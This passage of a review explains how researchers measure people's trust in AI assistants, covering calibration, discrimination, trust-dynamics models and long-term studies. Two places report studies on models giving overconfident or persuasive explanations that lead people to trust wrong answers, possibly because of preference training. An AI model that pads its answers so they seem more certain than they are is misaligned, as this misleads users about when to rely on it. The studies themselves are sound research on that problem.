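Most studies last a single session, so they can't show whether people keep relying on an AI in the same way. Short sessions also provide little data about each individual. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each person judged eight reviews on which the AI was wrong, and people were right about 55% of the time on their own. One participant's RSR therefore rests on about four decisions, and a single change of mind could move it by 25 percentage points. Four decisions per person are enough to compare groups of 100 people, but not to tell one user whether she relies on an AI too much.

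Open-ended chat is harder still, because there may be no separate piece of advice to accept or reject. Someone who asks for comments on her business plan might adopt two suggestions, rewrite a third and ask a follow-up question about a fourth. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly developed these measures for tasks with fixed answers and have hardly explored what to use for generative AI.

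A company could make part of this comparison by planting errors. It might, for example, put a wrong date or sum into some of the insurance clerk's drafts, count how many of these errors she corrects, and check how often she makes a correct passage wrong. This would measure over-reliance and under-reliance, in the traditional sense, in her real work. It would miss the errors nobody thought to plant, and the company would have to catch any faulty letters before they reached a customer.

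## Comparing people's confidence in the AI with its accuracy

Researchers can ask people how likely they think an AI's answers are to be right, then compare these percentages with how often the AI is right. Whether a person accepts an answer doesn't show how confident she was in it. The insurance clerk might send a letter that she thinks is only 60% likely to be right, because she has thirty more to write. A nurse might reject a dose that she thinks is 90% likely to be right, because a mistake could kill someone.

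Researchers can ask people about each answer ("How likely is this to be correct?") or about a type of task ("Out of 100 tax questions, how many would the assistant get right?"). They can check both kinds of estimate against the assistant's actual accuracy, which they can't do with a questionnaire score. The method also works for people who have no answer of their own before they ask the assistant.

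### Calibration error and discrimination

Calibration error is the distance between people's confidence and the AI's accuracy. The most common version is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by how confident people were in them, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

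Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. A perfect score is 0. ECE ignores the direction of each error, so researchers have to subtract accuracy from average confidence to see whether people trust the AI too much or too little.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the person was more confident in the correct one, with ties counting as half:

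AUC = P(*C*correct > *C*wrong) + ½ P(*C*correct = *C*wrong)

where *C* is the person's confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose an assistant gets 95% of recipe questions and 65% of tax questions right, and users ask about both equally often. Its overall accuracy is 80%. Anna reports 80% confidence in every answer, Ben reports 95% for recipes and 65% for tax, and Carla reports 100% for recipes and 90% for tax.

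| Measure | Anna (80%, 80%) | Ben (95%, 65%) | Carla (100%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | 0 points | +15 points |
| Average error by topic | 15 points | 0 points | 15 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.170 |

Anna is 80% confident in the AI's answers on both recipes and tax, which is 15 points too low for recipes and 15 points too high for tax. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is still zero, because all the answers fall into one bin, where the two errors cancel out and confidence and accuracy both average 80%. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of well-calibrated trust unless researchers also check each topic or report discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

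Carla's average error by topic is as large as Anna's, but she knows which topic to doubt. A general warning to trust the assistant less could help Carla, but Anna needs to learn that it is worse at tax. Even Ben, who knows the assistant's record exactly, has an AUC of only 0.73, because he can't tell its right tax answers from its wrong ones.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise the score. People get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, so researchers can base participants' pay on the score.

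### What language models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so on multiple-choice questions the researchers could read the probability that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 each gave to its chosen answer. On trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

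In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its explanation, but not its confidence. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. In the second, the researchers gave 179 other people explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The table shows the results. "Matched wording" means that the stated confidence fitted the model's own.

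| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE, people with ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE, people with matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people with ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

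When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they were too confident in the models and only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence was a much better indicator of whether an answer was right, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

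The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence in the AI. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, because the researchers selected questions evenly across its confidence levels. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated its score by 22 points. This overestimate can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on which answers people trusted more.

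Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may contribute to overconfident explanations, since people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. If so, training a model to please users may also make its answers harder for them to judge.

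The gain from matched wording comes from a simulation. Participants saw each level of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. They chose these cut-offs to get the best results on the same data, which overstates the gain. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.20 and its AUC 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

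Better calibration did not improve people's own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they rarely knew a better one. The same doubt may be more useful outside an experiment, where a patient who doubts an answer about her medicine can ask a pharmacist.

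All three models are now old, so the figures say little about how well people judge an assistant in late 2026.

### Showing people the AI's uncertainty

Experiments that show people how uncertain an AI is have had mixed results. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), studies from before language models found that showing uncertainty as a percentage can improve trust calibration, though people can find displays of uncertainty hard to interpret and act on. With language models, the phrasing matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions and relied less on the AI's wrong answers when these began with "I'm not sure, but…". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective.

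In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer. One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no information about uncertainty.

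Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement. But people who saw the diagram checked less, following links on 32% of questions compared with 56% in the group without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people judged the answer from the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence.

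None of the displays significantly changed people's confidence in the AI, improved the accuracy of their final answers, or made them better at accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. People rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which is enough to compare their confidence in right and wrong answers but not to calculate a calibration error.

One reason may be that the displayed uncertainty was unreliable. If a display shows low uncertainty for wrong answers, people who follow it closely will trust those answers more. For the single percentage and the diagram, the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty. They did not select answers with good estimates, because they wanted to reproduce current practice. They note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by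 giving a model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as the user's, and comparing its confidence in each case.

This may partly explain why matched wording looked better in the earlier study, which used the model's internal probabilities and tuned the cut-offs to fit the results. A company could do something similar by checking how often its assistant is right when it reports 90% confidence and correcting the figure before showing it to anyone.

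People may also respond to any warning by trusting everything less. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three ways of reducing over-reliance on a language model and found that they tended to reduce useful reliance as well. Highlighting uncertainty had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the system. Only a disclaimer about relying on the AI made reliance more appropriate, and only on questions from a law school admission test.

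### Disclosing limitations

A developer could also explain an AI's weaknesses before people start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each person judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

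The researchers wrote five introductions to the system. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth added a disclosure that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction. For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six benchmarks of the AI's performance.

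Only the disclosure of limitations had a reliable effect, and it was small. Compared with the introduction without examples, it significantly changed the distance for trust on three of the six benchmarks and the distance for estimated accuracy on four. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent. Together, the introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in calibration. On a 30-item trust questionnaire, the disclosure had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

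Calibration did not improve noticeably over the 15 cases either. This is not surprising, because the researchers never told participants which predictions were right.

The set of cases a person saw explained about a third of the variation in calibration, and the researchers conclude that people noticed differences in the AI's performance. However, the sets explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in ratings, so much of the variation in calibration probably came from differences in the AI's accuracy rather than from people noticing them. For example, if everyone had given a rating of 70, people who saw an AI with 70% accuracy would have been perfectly calibrated, while those who saw one with 50% accuracy would have been 20 points off.

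Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy were closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93). This could mean that an accuracy estimate is a good substitute for a trust rating, or that people gave similar answers because the three sliders were similar. An accuracy estimate still wouldn't measure whether people trust an assistant's aims, as in the holiday example.

### Correcting the AI's mistakes

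People's estimates of an AI's accuracy can also change while its actual accuracy stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each of three rounds.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked images in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Some said only whether the AI was right, while others also corrected the boxes. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy fell between the first and third rounds. People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the AI had got worse, but their estimates of its accuracy (p = 0.050) and their trust scores were not significantly lower than the other group's. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents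 this feedback as lowering both, as an earlier study that this experiment extends had found.

The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used an AI that classified passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that had most influenced each decision. This time, participants' estimates of its accuracy rose between the first and third rounds, and giving feedback did not significantly affect those estimates or their trust in the AI.

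Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that missed faces are obvious and memorable, whereas people could gradually come to accept the AI's choice of words. But the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the text system explained its decisions. The statistical tests compared estimates between rounds, not with the true figure of 80%, so they can't show whether people became better or worse calibrated. They do show that a company should not treat a rise in estimated accuracy as a sign that users have noticed an improvement, because these participants' estimates drifted even though they had recognised at least three-quarters of the errors.

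### When there is no right answer to compare with

Measuring calibration, like measuring reliance, requires a record of which answers were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers now apply trust calibration to decisions for which no such record exists. They borrow a distinction from decision theory between "small worlds", where the options and possible outcomes are known, and "large worlds", where some are unknown or unknowable.

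In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was well placed, but that is little evidence that she made a good decision. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

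Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind trust calibration. The first is that someone can tell whether the AI's output was correct, which is possible for the length of a path but not for many larger decisions. The second is that the benchmark is stable, although an AI can change the user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change the standard by which she judges its advice. The third is that the question is fixed, so the user only has to decide whether to trust the answer. The hiker asked which path was shorter when she should have asked about shelter, and measuring her trust in the answer would not reveal that mistake.

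One reply is that researchers only need to formalise the decision better. For example, they could extend Guo and colleagues' framework to the hiker's decision by assigning values to speed, shelter and safety, then calculating the best choice.

Benk and Sokol answer that this framework works only because someone has already settled what the options are and how much each outcome is worth, which is the difficult part in a large world. They would rather judge how well a person structured the decision and whether she chose a sensible strategy, though they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after her injury. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and object only to its use as a general standard.

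Their point about correct answers is the weakest of the three. Nobody knows today whether it will rain tomorrow, but we can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains after she says 70%. A company could check an AI's estimates of injury risk in the same way if it knew what had happened to thousands of hikers. This requires many similar cases and someone to record the results, but nobody has to know the correct answer when the AI makes its estimate.

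The problem of changing goals is harder to avoid. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad. At first she cares most about living near her parents, but after an hour of conversation she cares more about the salary. If the assistant advises her to go, the advice looks bad by her first standard and good by her second. A researcher could ask her to write down her goals beforehand, then judge the advice by both standards. But if the two judgments differed, the researcher would have no formula for choosing between them, and the assistant may have caused her goals to change.

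Calibration therefore suits questions about tax rules, drug interactions, contract dates and whether code passes its tests, as well as forecasts about many similar cases. Benk and Sokol's criticism applies to decisions such as whether to confront a sister or what kind of business to start, where a large part of the problem is working out what matters.

Many conversations include both factual questions and requests for advice. For example, a woman with a job offer may ask an assistant whether to leave her current job, how much notice she must give and whether she would lose her pension. A researcher can compare her confidence in the answers about notice and pensions with the facts. But even if that confidence were perfectly calibrated, it would not show that she was right to trust the assistant's advice to leave.

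## How trust changes from one interaction to the next

People's trust in an assistant changes as they watch it succeed and fail, so a single measurement describes only one moment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, criticise most research on trust in automation for taking such a "snapshot", usually with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two people can give the same final rating even if one has been gaining trust all session and the other losing it. A company that saw only the final ratings would treat both users alike, though the second may be about to stop using the product.

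### Ratings after every trial

To see the path, researchers ask for a rating after every trial, once the person has acted on the AI's output and usually learned whether it was right. The drop after an error is the rating just before the error minus the rating just after it. The recovery time is the number of further trials before the rating returns to its old level. The area under the trust curve is the sum of the ratings over the session, and dividing it by the number of trials gives the person's average trust. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the AUC that measures discrimination.)

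A large area can be a sign of misplaced trust, as when a person keeps rating their trust in a failing system 9 out of 10. Recovery time can't always be measured, because a session may end while trust is still low. Researchers then know only that recovery takes more trials than the session had left.

An assistant can also respond to these ratings as they come in. In *Adjust for Trust*, the assistant gave reasons for its advice when a user's trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high. In experiments with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%.

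### A model of changing trust

Because constant questions interrupt people's work, Guo and Yang estimate trust mainly from the system's record of successes and failures, with only occasional ratings from the user. Their model predicts

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* stands for good experience and *b* for bad. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The starting values represent what the person believed beforehand. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and the fraction is its average.)

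Suppose, for illustration, that a new user starts with *a* = *b* = 2, so her trust is 0.5, and that each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 3 to *b*. After ten successes, her trust is 12/14, or 0.86. One failure cuts it to 12/17, or 0.71, and she then needs 18 more successes to get back to 0.86.

The final value depends only on how many successes and failures she has seen, whatever their order. The table compares the results for the same user after ten successes and one failure, with the failure either first or last.

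| Measure | Failure first | Failure last |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after all 11 trials | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average trust over the 11 trials | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Drop after the failure | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Successes needed to regain the earlier level | 3 | 18 |

A questionnaire at the end would show no difference between the two sessions. But if the user had been deciding all along whether to accept the system's advice, she would probably have rejected much more of it in the first session.

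As experience accumulates, each new trial matters less and trust settles down. If the system is right a fraction *r* of the time, trust approaches

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

where *w*ₛ is the weight of a success and *w*_f the weight of a failure. With a system that is right 90% of the time, our user settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If we read this as her estimate of the chance that the next answer is right, she is 15 points too low, and no amount of further experience will correct her. Her trust is stable without being calibrated. She would settle at 0.90 only if she gave successes and failures equal weight.

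### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones raised alerts, which were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one.

To predict one person's ratings, the model used data from the other 38 people, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models, because Guo and Yang adapted them to use only the drones' performance, and one normally also uses people's behaviour. When the new model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

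The researchers also sorted the participants into three types. A "Bayesian decision maker's" trust changes as the model predicts, an "oscillator's" trust swings widely, and a "disbeliever" reports low trust throughout. But one of the two measures they used for sorting was the model's prediction error, so "oscillator" is partly a label for anyone whose trust the model predicts badly.

They suggest that a home robot could use such a model to detect an unexpected drop in its owner's trust and then try to regain it. That would help an owner who had overreacted. But if the robot had just forgotten her medicine, her lower trust would be correct, and the robot should not try to raise it.

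### Do people overreact to failures?

Researchers have often found that failures change trust more than successes do. Part of this difference would appear in anyone who learns from experience, so it doesn't by itself show that people judge machines too harshly. If our user now gave successes and failures an equal weight of 1, then after ten successes, another success would raise her trust by about 0.01, while a failure would lower it by about 0.06. She already expected a success, so she would learn little from it. With a failure weight of 3, a failure would lower her trust by 0.15.

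To find out whether people overreact to failures, researchers therefore have to estimate the weights instead of comparing the sizes of rises and falls in trust. Guo and Yang did this and found that failures generally had the larger weight. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a missed threat may do far more harm than a correct alert does good, and people may take that into account when they rate their trust. Asking them how accurate they think the system is would distinguish this from overreaction, since the consequences of an error should not affect their answers.

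### Accuracy, explanations and the timing of errors

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology studied how trust changed as people estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. Each participant's AI was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or not.

People trusted the accurate AI significantly more than the less accurate one. Over the 20 cases, their stated trust in the accurate AI rose, and their reliance on its advice did not decline. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they did increase trust in the accurate AI. It is reassuring that they did not do the same for the less accurate one.

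The next experiment, *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), tested how the timing of errors affects trust. The 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice. Stated trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered. The researchers conclude that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

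Guo and Yang's model matches half of this, since a failure after a long run of successes causes a smaller drop in trust, as the table shows. But that drop also takes more successes to undo, whereas Kahr and colleagues suggest that recovery is quicker after late errors. With the illustrative weights, recovery can take 18 successes, more than the 14 cases in a session, so those weights, at least, do not suit these participants. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the model gives an error from the first minute as much weight as one from the last, while a real person may stop thinking about an error after a few good answers. Another is that "recovered" may only mean that the remaining difference was too small for a statistical test to detect.

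A product's design can also change how people react to errors. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) compares early and late errors and reports that their timing had no significant effect once users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. A clerk who can edit a faulty draft letter may react more calmly to the fault than one who has to accept or reject the whole letter.

Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports that stated trust and reliance changed differently over time, and that first experiences could anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants became more tolerant of errors as they got used to a system, and Kahr warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

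The model shows how tolerance could become a problem when an assistant gets worse. Suppose our user has seen 100 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, so her trust is 0.74. An update then cuts its accuracy to 50%. After 20 more answers, ten of them wrong, her trust is still 0.62. A new user with the same starting values who had seen only those 20 answers would be at 0.27. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes a system's ability never changes, but companies update assistants every few months. A version for such assistants would need to give old experience less weight.

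### Ratings that do not move

The model also assumes that every success or failure shifts trust a little, but people often give the same trust rating as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people completed ten trials each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

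In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the report did not change at all. Counting these, 76.4% of the changes were smaller than five points.

To judge whether people learned enough from each result, the researchers compared the reports with a benchmark:

belief = (*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p*₀ is the person's first belief, *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers so far, and *S* is the number of observations that would carry as much weight as her first belief. This is Guo and Yang's formula with equal weights for success and failure. If she starts at 80% and *S* is 10, one correct answer should raise her belief to about 82%, and one wrong answer should lower it to about 73%.

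On average, reports moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494), largely because many reports didn't change at all. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, so these moved almost as far as the benchmark.

A model with no change in trust best described 233 of the 656 ten-trial sequences that Biswas and colleagues could classify. They warn against concluding that some people learn and others don't, because their method classifies sequences of reports, not people. Many participants had a no-change sequence in only one of their three tasks. The classification is also unreliable, since the method correctly identified only 60% of simulated sequences with no updating.

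People can also report the same number after their belief has changed. In the example above, a person who answers in multiples of five would stay at 80 after a success and drop to 75 after a failure. The data partly fit this explanation, since reports were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected.

The slope of 0.949 has a similar weakness. Suppose a participant's belief falls by half the right amount after each of two failures, but she moves the slider only after the second. Her single recorded change then looks like the right response to one failure, although she learned too little from both.

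Unchanged reports did sometimes go with worse calibration. Among people who never changed their report in 30 trials, the average gap between their belief about the AI's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 29.5 points at both the start and end of a task. For everyone else, it shrank from 30.5 to 21.1 points. The two groups had seen equally surprising results, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers calculated accuracy from the same ten trials that participants had just watched, so people who only followed a lucky or unlucky run would also appear to improve.

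These results also raise a doubt about the drone experiment. If ratings mostly stay the same, it may be hard to predict a person's trust more accurately than by repeating her last rating, and Guo and Yang did not compare their model with that method.

If users don't react to single results, a developer might do better to show them a summary, such as "right on seven of your last ten questions", though Biswas and colleagues did not test one. If users' beliefs change but they go on using the AI as before, more evidence about its accuracy is unlikely to help.

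### Errors that people do not notice

In the experiments so far, researchers told people when the AI was wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that more than 200 participants trusted a language model's wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary ones. Their trust on each task depended mainly on that task's explanation, and little carried over from earlier tasks. But when people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, their trust gradually fell, and a run of good explanations restored it.

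The weak carry-over seems to contradict Guo and Yang's view that trust depends heavily on what came before. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a busy person can judge a drone's alert by little except the drone's record, but someone reading a chatbot's explanation can evaluate the explanation itself. If so, models from research on alarms and autopilots will overestimate how much an assistant's past errors protect people from being misled by its next one.

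An error that nobody notices can raise trust, because the user counts it as a success. Our user settled at 0.75 with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, but only because she noticed every error. If she noticed one error in three, she would settle at 0.91, which happens to be almost perfectly calibrated. If she noticed one in ten, she would settle at 0.97 and trust the assistant too much, even though she still weighted each failure she saw three times as heavily as a success.

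### What one session can show about durability

These experiments are short, like most research on AI-assisted decisions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes that research as largely confined to single sessions. A single session can show whether trust responds to an error and begins to recover, but longer studies are needed to find out whether the recovery lasts until the following week.

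Laboratory experiments probably make trust look easier to recover than it is. Paid participants stay after an error and see the system succeed again. At home, a user whose trust has fallen to 0.71 may close the app and never see the 18 successes that would restore it. The researchers also reveal each result immediately, which Guo and Yang acknowledge their model requires. The man who deducted his home office gets his result months later. By then he may have had dozens of good answers from the same chatbot, and none of these experiments shows how much one late failure would affect his trust.

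The time needed for a given number of trials also depends on how often a person uses the system. The insurance clerk, who drafts forty letters a day, could see 18 successes in one morning, while someone who consults a drug-interaction checker twice a year would need nine years.

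## Trust over weeks and months: panel studies and usage records

Research that returns to the same people over time is usually called long-term, though it may last only a few days. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for reporting how researchers evaluated an AI system, sorts evaluations by duration. Its examples of long-term work include a six-month deployment and a three-day study.

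Companies have longer records because their products log every session. But logs show only what people did, and people can do the same thing for different reasons. A user who stops checking an assistant's answers may have learned that they are reliable, or may have stopped paying attention.

### What each design can establish

In a randomised trial with repeated sessions, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and have them use it for days or weeks. In a panel study, they ask the same people the same questions at intervals, while those people use whatever tools they like. In a field study, they follow people who use a system at work or at home, often by interviewing them.

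| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with repeated sessions | Whether a feature of the assistant changes people's ratings or behaviour over time | Whether people would act the same way unpaid and unobserved |
| Panel study | Whether the same people's attitudes and habits change | What caused the change |
| Field study | How people fit a system into their lives, and the reasons they give | How common the pattern is, and what caused it |
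| Product log | What a very large number of users did | What they thought, and usually whether the output was right |

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, also discuss simulated users, which can quickly produce months of conversation. Simulations may help researchers decide what to look for, but researchers need real people to find out whether trust changes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people in trials know researchers are recording their conversations, so they may talk to a chatbot differently from people who use it for their own purposes.

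Long studies also lose participants. Suppose 100 people start a study, half rating their trust at 8 out of 10 and half at 4. If 20 of the people who gave a 4 leave, the average rises from 6.0 to 6.5, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this false trend by analysing only the people who finish, but the results then exclude those who left. Paying people to stay reduces dropout but hides who would otherwise have left.

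Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that excitement about a new tool, or belief in it, can distort people's views before they settle. People also learn to use a tool better. If a user's ratings rise because she has learned to ask clearer questions, the assistant has become more useful to her, even though the model is the same.

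But the model may change during the study. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) dates several such changes in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model and removed GPT-4o from the menu, then restored it after users objected. In late September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A researcher who followed ChatGPT users from July to September would have struggled to tell which system they trusted.

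Researchers can keep a model from changing during a study by using a fixed version, if the developer offers one. The newest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and OpenAI never released one for the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. A study with a fixed model also becomes less relevant as it goes on, because the public moves to newer ones.

### Ratings that rise with familiarity

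People can come to think better of an assistant within days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third group's had no personal information. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the researchers analysed data from 992 of them.

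In every group, ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point by the fifth day. Ratings of closeness and usefulness rose at about the same rate, and people also became more willing to take the chatbot's advice. Personalisation did not significantly affect the rise in competence, closeness or usefulness ratings. Ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's responses were did not change.

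This looks like growing trust, but it's unclear what the chatbot did to earn it. Participants had only a few days to try its advice on a partner or friend, and nobody assessed whether the advice was good. If the answers had seemed better each day, the appropriateness ratings should have risen too, unless they were already near the top of the scale. People may have just become more comfortable with the chatbot.

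Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they randomised the kind of personalisation, not the number of sessions, so they had no comparison group that used the chatbot only once. People could also have become more generous as they got used to the questions.

People's trust in a new assistant may come partly from their experience with one they already use. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. They then asked 110 of these users to talk to a generic chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. At first, people saw Study Bot differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge, and their opinion of their companion strongly predicted their opinion of Study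 Bot.

Hwang and colleagues measured perceptions, such as how capable of thinking and planning the bot seemed, rather than trust. If trust works in the same way, a user's trust in a new chatbot after a month may depend more on their previous chatbot than on the new one. Such trust would be unwarranted even if its level happened to be right. Dropout could also explain why the average gap shrank. Only 84 of the 110 participants stayed to the end, and those who left may have been the ones who found Study Bot least like their companion.

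People's confidence in an AI's answer can also diverge from their confidence that they could check it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants remained confident that the solutions they got with ChatGPT were correct, but on harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it.

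By the third survey, 47.8% of answers to the most complex of four mathematical problems were right. The share of people who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher, and the share who thought they could prove it was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it. A single question about trust would not have distinguished people who believed an answer because they had checked it from those who believed it but knew they couldn't check it.

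The study is too small to establish a trend. It had 21 participants in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, and some people left while others joined. The share of daily users rose from 52.4% (11 of 21) to 95.7% (22 of 23), but the same rise would have occurred without anyone changing their habits if the original 11 had stayed and 11 newcomers had already been daily users. The researchers ran no statistical tests and call their results exploratory. They also asked only participants who used ChatGPT on a problem whether they believed the solution, so the figures for belief and accuracy may come from partly different people.

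### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

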